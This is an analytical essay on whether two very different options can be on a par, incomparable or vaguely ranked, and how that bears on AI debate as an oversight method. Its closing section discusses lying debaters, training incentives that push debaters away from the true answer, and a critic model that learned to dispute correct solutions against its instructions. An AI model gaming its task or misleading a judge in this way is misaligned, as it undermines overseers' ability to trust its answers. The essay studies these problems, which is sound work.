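A clear definition of parity would help to show what its defenders are claiming, even if nobody has proved that parity exists. *Modeling parity and incomparability* (Rabinowicz, 2007) builds on Joshua Gert's suggestion that comparisons of value are assessments of preferences. On this approach, Alaska is better than Bali if the traveller is rationally required to prefer Alaska. The two are equally good if she is rationally required to be indifferent, and on a par if she may rationally prefer either one.

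Two fully informed and perfectly rational travellers could therefore disagree about the trips without either being mistaken. Both would have to prefer Alaska+ to Alaska, since it is better, but one who prefers Bali to Alaska may still prefer Bali to Alaska+. This explains the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

The analysis also leads to more relations than Chang's four. A person can prefer the first option, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no attitude of this kind. Each of these may be permissible or not, and at least one must be, which gives

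2⁴ − 1 = 15

combinations. Four of them permit preferences in both directions and so count as parity. Two options are incomparable when the only permissible response is to have no such attitude. Rabinowicz presents the fifteen as logical possibilities, some of which may never occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines imprecise equality in the same way as parity, so in his scheme Parfit and Chang are talking about the same relation.

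On this analysis, part of the disagreement with Raz may also be verbal. When a traveller may reasonably choose either of two trips, Raz calls them incomparable, while Rabinowicz keeps that word for cases in which she should neither prefer one trip nor be indifferent between them. But the analysis depends on the theory that facts about value are facts about which attitudes are fitting, and Chang notes that one might reject this theory. Johan Gustafsson has also argued that if Chang's reasoning proves a fourth relation of value, similar reasoning proves a fourth kind of preference, which Rabinowicz's list does not include.

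Carlson defines parity without mentioning preferences. He starts from "better than", written ≻, and defines a relation he calls "almost better than", here written ⋟. Option x is almost better than y if x is not better than y and at least one of these conditions holds:

- everything better than x is better than y, or ∀z (z ≻ x → z ≻ y);
- everything worse than y is worse than x, or ∀z (y ≻ z → x ≻ z).

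Two options are then on a par if neither is better than the other, but a third option is better than one of them and almost better than the other. They are also on a par if neither is better than the other, but one of them is better than a third option and the other is almost better than it.

Suppose a travel agent keeps improving the Alaska trip by the smallest possible steps. Eventually she reaches a trip that is not better than Bali, although any further improvement would make it better. That trip is better than the original Alaska trip and almost better than Bali, so the original Alaska trip and Bali are on a par.

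Under this definition, parity has the formal features that Chang expects. Nothing is on a par with itself. If Alaska is on a par with Bali, then Bali is on a par with Alaska. Two trips that are each on a par with Bali need not be on a par with each other, as Alaska and Alaska+ show.

Carlson argues that the definition picks out comparable options because the agent's last trip differs only slightly from one that is better than Bali. This is a version of the chaining argument, and he admits that anyone committed to the three standard relations will reject this inference. He concludes only that if parity exists, it fits his definition. Raz could accept the same description of the trips and still call them incomparable.

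### A model with a range of weights

A small calculation shows how all three judgments in the small-improvement argument can be true together. Give each trip a score for warmth and a score for wilderness: Alaska (2, 9), Bali (9, 2) and Alaska+ (2.2, 9.2). Let w be the weight on warmth and 1 − w the weight on wilderness. A trip's total is then

V = w × warmth + (1 − w) × wilderness.

If warmth had a single weight, one of any two trips would be better or the two would be equal. Suppose instead that any weight w from 0.3 to 0.7 is admissible, and that one trip is better than another only if its total is higher at every admissible weight. The totals are 9 − 7w for Alaska, 9.2 − 7w for Alaska+, and 2 + 7w for Bali.

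| Weight on warmth | Alaska | Alaska+ | Bali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.90 | 7.10 | 4.10 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.70 | 5.50 |
| 0.60 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 6.20 |
| 0.70 | 4.10 | 4.30 | 6.90 |

Alaska+ beats Alaska by 0.2 at every weight, so it is better. Alaska beats Bali only when w is below 0.5, and the improvement raises that threshold only to about 0.514. Bali wins at higher weights, so neither version of Alaska is better than Bali, and Bali is not better than either of them. To make Alaska better than Bali, the agent would have to raise both of Alaska's scores by more than 2.8 points.

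The model also helps with the chaining argument. If Alaska's warmth stays at 2 while its wilderness score gradually falls from 9, Bali wins at every admissible weight once that score is below 5. This is true even at (2, 4), where Alaska still has more wilderness than Bali and the comparison involves a trade-off. Boot's lopsided cases can therefore have a clear answer when evenly matched ones do not. Above 5, the better trip depends on the weight, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether to call the trips on a par or incomparable.

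The model assumes that warmth and wilderness have exact scores and that a holiday's value is a weighted sum of them. Parfit doubted that such precision exists, and Chang says that "weightings" is only a loose metaphor for how different considerations combine. The model also does not explain why a weight of 0.3 is admissible and 0.29 is not. It implies that trips with different scores are never equally good, since their totals cannot match at every weight. Parfit would welcome this result, because he thought that very different things could not be precisely equal. But Chang thinks that coffee with whisky might be exactly as enjoyable as coffee with chocolate, at least if enjoyment is too coarse to be ranked finely.

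Comparing the trips weight by weight also matters, because the ranges of their totals don't show that Alaska+ is better at every weight. The totals run from 4.1 to 6.9 for Alaska and from 4.3 to 7.1 for Alaska+, so the ranges overlap. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) includes a proof that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity.

The model also gives no reason to prefer any one of the three readings. Rabinowicz can treat each weight as a permissible pattern of preference, and Raz can say that two trips are comparable only when all the weights rank them the same way. As Elson explains, people who think that "better" is merely vague can treat each weight as an acceptable way to make the word precise, so that "Alaska is better than Bali" is neither true nor false.

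### What turns on the choice among them

On all three readings, a judge who ranks the trips or calls them equally good is wrong. The judge could truthfully say instead that the trips are on a par or roughly equal, if they are, but if they are incomparable, the judge could only list the relations that do not hold.

This matters for choice because Chang thinks a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. A positive fact about how the trips compare could justify the traveller in choosing either, but no such fact would exist if they were incomparable. *Hard Choices* uses this as a reason to doubt that hard choices involve incomparable options, since people seem able to choose rationally between careers or places to live. Raz would reply that the traveller only needs to know that both trips are eligible.

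Boot argues that parity would make no difference to what the traveller should do. Whether the trips are on a par or incomparable, neither is worse, so she may choose either. Neither is better, so reason does not determine which she should choose. They are not equally good, so it may matter to her which one she gets. In both cases she also has to remember her earlier choices, or she could lose out through a series of exchanges like those in the money pump. Chang argued in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that "rationally permissible" has three senses, and that distinguishing them shows what parity contributes. Boot finds this hard to accept, because Chang says in one part of that article that either choice is permissible between incomparable options, and in another that reason gives no answer about them.

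Boot seems right that, on both views, the traveller may book either trip. But someone who asks a judge how Alaska and Bali compare wants to know more than which trips they may book. If the trips are on a par, that is a positive answer to the question, and a debate that ends with "neither is better" has not yet given it.

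## Could one option be better, or the two equal, after all?

Raz, Parfit and Chang all accept that neither Alaska nor Bali is better and that the two are not equally good. Other philosophers accept trichotomy, so they hold that one trip is better or the two are equally good. They must explain why a careful traveller finds every premise of the small-improvement argument convincing when, on their view, the premises cannot all be true. Their explanations appeal to her ignorance, to the logic of the word "better", or to its vagueness.

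### A ranking that nobody can find

Perhaps there is a ranking and the traveller doesn't know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Forrester (2022) and adds that the knowledge needed to rank the options may be hard or even impossible to get. According to *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022), Regan argues that a ranking always exists because practical reason requires one, at least for "good" in the sense used by the philosopher G. E. Moore.

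Take the holiday scores for warmth and wilderness again: Alaska (2, 9), Alaska+ (2.2, 9.2) and Bali (9, 2). Suppose warmth has a single correct weight, which nobody knows. If it is below 0.5, Alaska is better than Bali, and if it is above 0.5, Bali is better. Either way, the premise that neither is better is false. If the weight is exactly 0.5, Alaska and Bali are equally good, but Alaska+ is better than Bali, so the premise that it isn't is false. The argument therefore fails whatever the weight is. On these numbers, the traveller could even say that either Alaska or Bali is almost certainly better than the other, because only one weight makes them equal.

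Chang's main reply is the choice between sorbet and pie, where there is little the chooser could fail to know. In a chapter of the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Chang adds that the ignorance view requires unbelievable precision. For every pair of very different careers, there would have to be an exact truth about whether one more dollar of salary makes one better than the other. Dorr and colleagues answer that this is no stranger than a familiar puzzle about vague words. Some careers are good and some are not, so if salaries change one cent at a time, at some point a single cent must make the difference. But that comparison only helps the ignorance view if "good career" has an exact boundary that nobody can find. Philosophers called epistemicists believe that all vague words have such boundaries. Someone who finds it unbelievable that "good career" has one will think the same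 of "better career".

Chang also asks what life would be like if one option were always at least as good as the other. She imagines an "Easy World", where people see at once which option is better, and a "Challenging World", where they have to work it out. In both, people can only discover what they ought to do and never get to decide it for themselves. Chang thinks hard choices give people the freedom to decide. This is a reason to hope the ignorance view is false, but not much evidence that it is false, since the world may leave people less freedom than they would like.

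Chang accepts that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but she denies that their ignorance is what makes the choices hard. A traveller choosing between two places she has never seen would learn something by visiting them, but she might come home as undecided as before.

### What follows from "not as good"

Dorr and colleagues approach the question through language. They argue that every comparative expression, from "taller" to "funnier" and "better", obeys a principle they call Comparability:

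If two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them must be at least as F as the other.

The principle's opening condition excludes things to which the word doesn't apply. The number five is not at least as blue as itself, so the principle doesn't require it to be comparable with the sky in blueness. Alaska and Bali both meet the condition, because each is at least as good a holiday as itself. If the principle is correct, one of the three standard relations therefore holds between them.

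The evidence for the principle comes from inferences that people make without hesitation. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If Alex had no more fun than Sam, then Sam had at least as much fun as Alex. But suppose that Alaska and Bali are incommensurable. Then "Alaska isn't as good as Bali" is true and "Bali is better than Alaska" is false, so the same form of inference leads from a truth to a falsehood. People aren't tempted by such inferences when it's obvious that a relation can hold in neither direction. For example, nobody concludes that a computer is part of a carburettor from the fact that the carburettor isn't part of the computer.

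A defender of incommensurability could reply that anyone who says "not as good as" takes for granted that the two things can be ranked. The inference would then be safe whenever the remark is appropriate. Dorr and colleagues test this reply by adding "might", because speakers usually still take the same things for granted when they add it. Someone who says "Ryan's Ferrari might be in the garage" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But someone who says "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's" doesn't seem to assume that the papers can be ranked. It would be bizarre to object that the speaker had no right to assume this.

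Another reply is that people have generalised too quickly, since most things they compare can be ranked. Dorr and colleagues point out that people don't usually make this kind of mistake. Most food is not pecan pie, yet nobody is tempted to reason "this is food, so it is not a pecan pie". But they acknowledge a referee's observation that "It is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's ..." sounds much less compelling than the shorter version, although the two should mean the same. They suggest that the longer phrase may reject the claim that follows it as inappropriate rather than false, and that a valid inference need not look valid. Still, if the inference's appeal depends on its wording, that appeal is weaker evidence about the logic of "better".

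### Good holidays and holidays that are not good

Dorr and colleagues' other argument starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which says that if x is F and y is not F, then x is more F than y. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. This principle is harder to give up. It doesn't look like a disguised version of Comparability, and denying it means saying that a good holiday need not be better than one that isn't good.

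A long list of trips could alternate between Alaska and Bali, improving from a miserable trip to a wonderful one so gradually that each is incommensurable with the next. Anyone who accepts the small-improvement argument should expect such lists to exist, since Bali is supposed to be incommensurable with both Alaska and Alaska+. If one of two neighbouring trips were good and the other were not, Strong Monotonicity would imply that the good one was better, and the two would not be incommensurable. So if any trip is good, its neighbours are good too, and so on along the list. Either every trip is good or none is, which is absurd.

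Defenders of incommensurability could reply that the list must break where a trip that isn't good comes next to one that is, and that these two trips are comparable. But trade-offs between warmth and wilderness are no easier at that point than anywhere else. The list would also need breaks between good and very good trips, and between very good and extremely good ones. Dorr and colleagues think that anyone who accepts so many breaks will soon have no incommensurability left.

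The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity, as Gustafsson has done for "good". *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) also answers the arguments from this principle and defends the possibility of incomparable values. The range of weights shows how the principle could fail. Suppose that a trip is good if its total is at least 5 at every admissible weight on warmth, from 0.3 to 0.7. A cruise that scores 5.5 for both warmth and wilderness is good. Bali is not, because its total drops to 4.1 when warmth has its lowest weight. But Bali scores higher than the cruise whenever the weight on warmth is above 0.5, so the cruise is not better at every weight.

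It sounds odd to call the cruise good, deny that Bali is good, and refuse to call the cruise better. A defender can avoid this by counting a trip as "not good" only if it scores below 5 at every weight. Strong Monotonicity then holds, and Bali is neither good nor not good. But this treats "good" as a vague word with borderline cases, which makes it hard to explain why "better" should not be vague in the same way.

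An argument from ordinary usage can also establish only so much. Dorr and colleagues allow that people can give a comparative a special meaning that has gaps. Logicians, for example, call one theory "at least as strong as" another when it entails the other, and for many pairs of theories, neither entails the other. Dorr and colleagues don't count this as a genuine comparative. But a philosopher could also use "better" to mean "better at every admissible weight", and that relation has gaps whatever the English word means. The traveller could then ask which of the two relations should guide her choice, and she couldn't answer that from the rules of English.

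In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl assume Comparability and use it to support further controversial conclusions. They acknowledge that philosophers who reject those conclusions may treat the conclusions as extra reasons to reject Comparability.

### Equally good, by a loose standard

The trips might also be equally good in the ordinary sense. Suppose a hiring committee's chair says that two candidates have equally good CVs, so the committee must look closely at their writing. A pedant asks whether one of them would have had the better CV after teaching one more class. Dorr and colleagues find this objection silly, although it has the same form as the small-improvement argument.

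They suggest that the standard of precision changes during the argument. When the traveller compares Alaska with Bali, she uses a coarse standard by which trips in the same broad class count as equally good. When she compares Alaska with Alaska+, she focuses on the price and adopts a finer standard by which the cheaper trip is better. Each of her judgments is true by the standard she is using at the time, but no single standard makes them all true. Alaska+ is no better than Alaska by the coarse standard, and by a fine enough one, either Alaska and Bali are no longer tied or Alaska+ is better than Bali.

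This may well describe many everyday ties, but a traveller can keep the fine standard in mind throughout. She can admit that $150 matters, look at Alaska and Bali with equal care, and still find that neither is better. Dorr and colleagues need to appeal to vagueness to explain that judgment.

### Bald, not bald, and neither definitely

Suppose a man has 8,000 hairs on his head. People who know the exact number may still be unable to say whether he is bald, because "bald" has no precise boundary. Suppose any boundary between 1,000 and 20,000 hairs would fit the way people use the word. Philosophers call each acceptable way of making a vague word precise a "sharpening". Under supervaluationism, a sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate.

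"He is bald" is true if the boundary is at 15,000 hairs and false if it is at 5,000, so it is indeterminate. "He is not bald" is indeterminate for the same reason. But "he is either bald or not bald" is true wherever the boundary is drawn, so it is definitely true even though neither half is definitely true.

The same reasoning applies to the holidays if each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is a sharpening of "better".

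| Weight on warmth | Which relation holds? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Alaska is better than Bali |
| Exactly 0.5 | Alaska and Bali are equally good |
| Above 0.5 | Bali is better than Alaska |

In each row, exactly one of the three relations holds, so trichotomy is definitely true. But no single relation holds in every row, so there is no answer to the question of which one holds. Even a traveller who knew all the facts couldn't truthfully say that Alaska is better, that Bali is better, or that they are equally good.

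Broome, Elson, Andersson, and Dorr and colleagues hold this view. They don't need to show that "better" is vague, since almost everyone agrees that it is. Elson and Andersson argue that if vagueness can explain the traveller's judgments, there is no need for a further kind of incomparability or a fourth relation of value. Chang objects that a word isn't vague just because there are several reasonable ways to weigh considerations. People who weigh liberty and equality differently have rival theories of justice, not merely different proposals for what "just" means.

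The vagueness view also explains why the premises seem true. People sometimes say that a borderline bald man isn't bald but isn't not bald either. They aren't contradicting themselves, because they mean that he isn't *definitely* one or the other. According to Dorr and colleagues, someone who says that neither trip is better likewise means that neither is definitely better, which is true and consistent with trichotomy. As evidence, they note that philosophers often hedge when they state the premises, writing that we "might claim" or "rationally judge" that neither option is better. But hedging is common in philosophy, and Chang asserts outright that none of the three relations holds in hard cases.

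### Broome's collapsing principle

So far, the vagueness view is only an alternative to incommensurability. Some pairs of options might be indeterminate and others incommensurable, as Raz believed. The philosopher John Broome tried to show that this mixture is impossible, using what he calls the collapsing principle. Applied to "better", the principle is that if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Broome reasoned that x has an advantage, because one can deny that y is better but can't deny that x is, and that any such advantage is enough to make x better.

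His argument needs a series of trips. Keep Bali fixed and improve the Alaska trip in small steps.

1. At the bottom of the series, the Alaska trips are definitely worse than Bali, and at the top they are definitely better.
2. Suppose that somewhere in the middle there are Alaska trips that are definitely incommensurable with Bali.
3. "Better than Bali" is vague, so between the incommensurable trips and the definitely better ones there is a borderline trip. It is neither true nor false that this trip is better than Bali.
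4. Since the borderline trip is an improvement on the incommensurable ones, it is false that Bali is better than it.
5. By the collapsing principle, it is therefore true that the borderline trip is better than Bali.
6. This contradicts step 3, so there are no incommensurable trips in the middle.

For every trip in the middle of the series, it must then be indeterminate both whether the trip is better than Bali and whether it is worse.

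The whole argument depends on step 5. Carlson called the collapsing principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), and Gustafsson later published another counterexample. Broome now considers one of Elson's counterexamples, about holidays, the most watertight. Elson imagines that he prefers large countries to countries that aren't large and cares about nothing else. All large countries are therefore equally good destinations for him, and all countries that aren't large are as good as each other. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case.

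It is false that Ireland is better than France, because Ireland isn't large. It is not false that France is better than Ireland, because France may count as large. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. But France can be better only if it is large, so France is definitely large. It is also false that France is better than China, and not false that China is better than France, so the principle implies that China is definitely better. That can be so only if France isn't large. The principle thus implies that France, which was supposed to be a borderline case, is both definitely large and definitely not large.

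In his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz, Broome accepts the counterexample but thinks it depends on an unusually contrived preference. He also points out that the example involves no incommensurability, since any two destinations are either ranked or equally good on every sharpening. He still believes the principle may hold in common cases. Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, noticed that Elson's example does not refute a weaker principle that would still rule out incommensurability. This principle says only that x must be either better than y or equally good. Broome sees no reason to accept it if the original is false.

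Dorr and colleagues offer a counterexample to Broome's collapsing principle that uses an ordinary comparative, "heavier". Workers are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, but it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the collapsing principle, the statue is heavier, so at least some of the crown belongs to it. By the same reasoning, all the bronze, including the crown, is heavier than the statue, so some of the crown does not belong to it. Together these conclusions imply that only part of the crown belongs to the statue, which is absurd. Broome could try to restrict his principle, because the vagueness here concerns what counts as the statue and not the word "heavier". But a principle that needs such restrictions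 is a weak basis for denying that incommensurability is possible.

Elson rejects the collapsing principle but still believes that apparent incommensurability is vagueness, so the vagueness view doesn't depend on that principle. Broome's chapter also relies on the observation that the Alaska trip, as it improves, seems to come steadily closer to being better than Bali. Vagueness explains this, because an improved trip is better than Bali on more sharpenings. Alaska is better on half the range of admissible weights, and Alaska+ on about 54 per cent. If both trips were definitely incommensurable with Bali, neither would be closer than the other to being better than Bali, at least in this sense. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive too, since closeness might have some other basis. Chang doubts that such a smooth series is always available, because a small change can introduce a new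 consideration or improve one feature while spoiling the whole.

### Can the traveller settle it by stipulation?

*Hard Choices* discusses indeterminacy in only one paragraph. Chang argues there that if it were indeterminate what someone should do, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard. Chang's chapter in Andersson and Herlitz develops the argument in full.

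Suppose it is indeterminate whether the actor Jason Statham is bald. If people need an answer, they can stipulate that he counts as bald, and no further question remains. But if someone stipulates that investment banking is a better career than interior design, it is still an open question how the two careers compare. Chang calls this open question a "resolutional remainder" and concludes that the comparison was never merely vague. She applies the argument to vagueness in the world as well as in language.

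Constantinescu and Williams suggest that the remainder is the anxiety or regret people feel after deciding arbitrarily when the stakes are high, as in choosing a career. Williams adds that people may be uneasy because others who were equally well informed could have stipulated differently. But the remainder is supposed to be an open question, not a feeling, and Chang gives a case where the question stays open even though no one cares much about the answer. A teacher who must say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful can pick one at random, but that doesn't settle which is more beautiful.

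Constantinescu has also proposed that vagueness works differently in questions of value, where stipulating a precise meaning may never settle the matter. Chang replies that this changes what people mean by vagueness. If making the word precise leaves the original question unanswered, she sees no reason to think that imprecision was the problem.

Dorr and colleagues reply more directly with the slowly improving list of trips. The list runs from miserable to wonderful, yet nobody wants to say of two neighbouring trips that one is good and the other isn't. This is how vague words behave, and Chang herself accepts that "good life" may be vague and that drawing its boundary is arbitrary. Dorr and colleagues find no difference between asking whether a trip is good and asking which of two trips is better. If people can arbitrarily decide where good trips begin, they should also be able to decide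 arbitrarily which of two neighbouring trips is better. And if disagreement about which trip is better is real disagreement, so is disagreement about where good trips begin.

Their reply seems strong, because the question Chang describes may stay open only because something practical depends on how a word is applied. Suppose a clinic offers free treatment to bald patients. The staff can stipulate that a borderline patient is bald, and someone may still ask whether he ought to receive the treatment, but that doesn't show that "bald" isn't vague. Similarly, a traveller who stipulates a weight of 0.4 on warmth has settled how she will use the word "better", and may still ask whether to give warmth that weight. Chang would answer that the clinic's rule is separate from baldness, whereas how the careers compare is the question itself. Her argument shows that people facing a hard choice want more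 than a decision about words, but not that there is a more definite fact for them to find.

### Changing course at a cost

Broome and Chang also disagree about what follows when someone makes two hard choices in a row. Suppose the traveller chooses Bali over Alaska+. The next day Alaska+ has sold out, and she chooses to exchange Bali for the original Alaska trip. She has ended up with Alaska when she could have had Alaska+, which is definitely better.

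If Bali is incommensurable with both versions of Alaska, she never chose a worse trip over a better one, and Broome finds it puzzling that she could do so badly without making a mistake. On the vagueness view, she did make one. Her first choice was wrong if the weight is below about 0.514, because Alaska+ is then better than Bali, and her second was wrong if it is above 0.5, because Bali is then better than Alaska. Every weight falls into at least one of these ranges, so she definitely chose a worse trip at some point, though there may be no answer to when. Broome counts this as an advantage of the vagueness view, but he doesn't conclude that she was bound to keep Bali. If her first choice was closer to being a mistake, exchanging the ticket may be a reasonable way to correct it, even though she ends up with a worse trip than Alaska+.

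Chang draws the opposite conclusion from Broome. People change careers, cities and plans, and often end up with something slightly worse than they could once have had. Chang calls this "normative leakage" and regards it as a normal part of a rational life, provided the options at each step are on a par. On the vagueness view, every such change involves a mistake somewhere, even if the blame can be divided between the two choices.

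Both accept that the vagueness view makes the traveller's pair of choices a mistake, so the example can't show which is right unless people agree on whether the choices were a mistake. That may depend on why she changed her mind. Losing a small discount seems reasonable if she discovered a new enthusiasm for glaciers, but it is harder to justify if nothing about her or the trips had changed.

### The status of "Alaska is better than Bali"

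What an honest debater can say about the two trips depends on which of these views is correct.

| View | Status of "Alaska is better than Bali" | Does one of the three standard relations hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (Regan, Forrester) | True or false, but unknown | Yes |
| Loose equality (suggested by Dorr and colleagues) | False by a coarse standard, because the trips are equally good | Yes |
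| Vagueness (Broome, Elson, Andersson) | Indeterminate | Yes, but it is indeterminate which |
| Rough equality (Parfit) | False | No |
| Parity (Chang) | False | No, a fourth relation holds |
| Incomparability (Raz) | False | No, and no other positive relation holds |

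## What can an honest debater say when neither option is better?

Suppose the traveller has every fact that matters about Alaska and Bali, and two AI systems debate which is the better holiday for her. Whether an honest debater can argue for a true answer depends on which view of the two trips is correct and whether the rules let the debaters choose their own answers.

### When the rules assign the sides

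Researchers often assign the sides in advance. Irving and colleagues believe that debate works best with two honest agents, but in their experiment they made one debater honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that honesty would be the best strategy if the honest debater could beat any liar. Each debater named a handwritten digit, and the two then took turns revealing single pixels of the image to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge, a small neural network, gave each possible digit a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won, whatever the scores of the other eight digits. With six pixels revealed, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. The same judge could identify only 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels.

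This scoring rule works as long as one debater has named the right digit. If the image showed a 3 and the debaters had to argue for 5 and 8, the rule would still produce a winner, but the winning answer would be wrong.

Alice must now argue that Alaska is better, and Bob that Bali is better. If the trips are on a par, both claims are false, so neither side is the honest one, and a judge who has to pick a winner endorses a falsehood. The same is true if the trips are roughly equal or incomparable. A researcher who labelled Alice's side "honest" and counted her wins would measure only how persuasive she was.

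Both debaters could still argue using only true statements. Alice can point to Alaska's wilderness and Bob to Bali's warmth, and each can refute the other's conclusion, since neither trip is better. It may well be harder to lie than to refute a lie here, but both refutations succeed and the judge must still pick a winner. One could treat the verdict as a ruling on who said the most useful true things rather than on which trip is better. But under the founding proposal, users of the trained system see only its opening answer, and a traveller who sees "Alaska" will take it as a ranking.

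On the vagueness view, the claims "Alaska is better" and "Bali is better" are neither true nor false. Alice can truthfully say that Alaska is better if warmth has a weight below 0.5, and Bob that Bali is better if the weight is above 0.5, but neither claim is true without its condition, which a forced verdict leaves out.

Only the ignorance view leaves an assigned side with a true claim to defend, unless the trips happen to be exactly equal. But the debaters may not know which side that is. Debate experiments usually give the debaters information that the judge lacks, as in the game with the digits. *Parity versus Ignorance* describes the ignorance view as one on which the chooser's ignorance is irresolvable, so there may be no such information to give. Neither debater could then sincerely assert its claim, and there would be little reason to expect the true claim to win more than half the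 time.

### When the debaters choose their answers

Researchers assign sides to debaters for experiments. In the training game that Irving and colleagues propose, debaters choose what to argue for and may both argue for the same thing, so "no one is forced to lie". An honest debater could therefore answer that neither trip is better.

Whether Alice gains by answering "neither" depends on the judge. Let q be the probability that the judge rules for "neither" when the other debater has named a trip. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. If both debaters give the same answer, each scores 0. If one names Alaska and the other Bali, each has an expected score of 0, assuming the two trips are equally likely to win. Alice's expected payoffs are as follows.

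| Alice's answer | Bob says Alaska | Bob says Bali | Bob says neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0 | 0 | 1 − 2q |
| Bali | 0 | 0 | 1 − 2q |
| Neither | 2q − 1 | 2q − 1 | 0 |

Whatever the other debater says, "neither" is the best answer for both Alice and Bob if q is above one half, and the worst if q is below one half. When q is below one half, training would teach both debaters to name a trip, even though the rules would allow the true answer.

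When honesty is the winning strategy, both debaters will tend to give the same answer. Irving and Askell say in a side note to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the rules can allow ties, and ties would be common with strong play, because a debater who disagrees with a true statement would lose. A tie between the debaters doesn't mean that neither trip is better, since Alice and Bob would also tie if Alaska were better and both said "Alaska".

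Forbidding ties would do little harm in this version of the game. If both debaters answer "neither", the judge endorses that answer whichever debater wins. The harm comes from allowing only "Alaska" or "Bali" as answers.

Agreement may be rarer in practice than this reasoning suggests. The critic in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment learned to quibble with correct solutions, even though its instructions were to confirm them. A debater trained to win might likewise dispute the claim that neither option is better.

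Whether a debater can honestly say "neither is better" also depends on which view is right. On the ignorance view, the statement is false unless the trips are exactly equal. On the vagueness view, it is not true either, although it is true that neither trip is *definitely* better. A debater who doesn't know which view is right could make a weaker claim, that nobody has shown either trip to be better and that a small discount on Alaska wouldn't change this. That claim is compatible with every view, but it doesn't tell the traveller whether to keep looking for an answer.

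### "Too dissimilar to compare"

Irving and colleagues come closest to discussing such an answer in the founding paper's passage on admitting ignorance. They worry that debaters will give misleading answers to questions that are too hard for them, and suggest that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that nobody can be confident of an answer, since the two places are "too dissimilar to compare". To defeat her, Bob would have to point to an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. An Alaskan advantage offsets Bali's if the judge considers the two incomparable.

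The passage treats incomparability as a reason for being ignorant. Irving and colleagues illustrate what they mean by ignorance with another example, in which two players have a 100-move debate about who would win a long board game. Alice says the game will take too long to settle. They then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that they could reach an answer. Otherwise Alice has shown that her ignorance was justified. But perfect play in the game still has a definite result, which a longer debate could reveal. If two holidays are on a par or incomparable, neither is better, so a longer debate could not reveal which is.

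Confusing the two could lead to bad advice. Irving and Askell say that an aligned AI system should recognise what it doesn't know and choose actions that work out either way. When it can't, they think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback that leaves time to gather more data. Waiting is sensible if the traveller's passport is in doubt. She has more time than the driver Irving and Askell mention, whose brakes have failed and who must swerve left or right around an obstacle. But if she knows that the trips are on a par, more data won't help her rank them, and both may sell out while she waits.

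Chang would object to the passage on two grounds. First, Alice need not be ignorant of anything. *Parity, interval value, and choice* states that Chang's cases are not ones where a standard relation holds but we don't know which. Second, very different things can still be compared. Lemon sorbet is very different from a saucer of mud, and everyone knows the sorbet tastes better. A thimbleful of sorbet gives less pleasure overall than a generous slice of apple pie, though the two pleasures are as different as they would be with a full bowl of sorbet.

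According to *Hard Choices*, two things are on a par if they are very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A teacher's grades give a rough idea of a neighbourhood, since two essays may both deserve a B without either being better or the two being exactly equal. Alice's remark about dissimilarity is therefore only half of an argument for parity, and she draws the wrong conclusion from it. She would also need to argue that the trips are in the same neighbourhood, which requires comparing them.

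Other philosophers would find different faults. Raz could accept that the trips are incomparable, but he would deny that this is ignorance. Regan would be happiest with the passage, because he thinks the chooser should admit to being unsure. The founding paper doesn't argue for Regan's view over the others. Its rules for judges would work better with separate answers for "I don't know" and "neither is better".

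### Who has to prove what?

Alice's claim that neither trip is better denies that any consideration settles the matter. She can't establish this by listing considerations that fail to settle it, because there may always be another. Bob needs only one that does. In the notation used earlier for the vacation game, the founding paper's rule makes Alice right when

∀b ∃a H(b, a) = 1,

in words, when for every advantage b that Bob can name for Bali, she can name an advantage a of Alaska that the judge accepts as offsetting it. This suits a debate well, since Bob has every reason to search for the advantage she can't answer. He must also be free to argue for Alaska, because her claim is equally false if Alaska is the better trip.

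But the rule fails if Bob may name only one advantage at a time. Suppose Bali is warmer, cheaper and closer, and Alaska has only its wilderness. The judge might accept that the wilderness offsets each of Bali's advantages separately, although the three together clearly outweigh it. Bob must therefore be able to present all of Bali's advantages together. The judge then has to weigh them against everything in favour of Alaska, which is the comparison the debate was meant to make easier.

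If Alice claims parity in Chang's sense, Bob has two more ways to refute her.

| Bob's objection | Alice's reply | What the judge must decide |
|---|---|---|
| One trip is better | Advantages of the other trip | Whether they offset the first trip's advantages |
| The trips are equally good | Alaska+, which is better than Alaska but not better than Bali | Whether both of those comparisons are correct |
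| The trips are incomparable | A series of trips rising in small steps from a terrible Alaska trip to this one | Whether comparability survives every step |

She answers the third objection with the disputed chaining argument. An honest debater who doubts that argument should claim only that neither trip is better and that the two are not equally good, and leave open whether they are on a par.

The burden of proof also depends on how the rules express the claim. In the model with a range of weights, Alaska is better only if it wins at every admissible weight. Alice now needs only two examples to show that neither trip is better. With a weight of 0.4 on warmth, Alaska wins by 6.2 to 4.8, and with a weight of 0.6, Bali wins by the same score. Bob has to show that a single trip wins throughout the range. He will probably reply that one of her weights is unreasonable, and the judge will have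 to decide which weights a sensible traveller could use.

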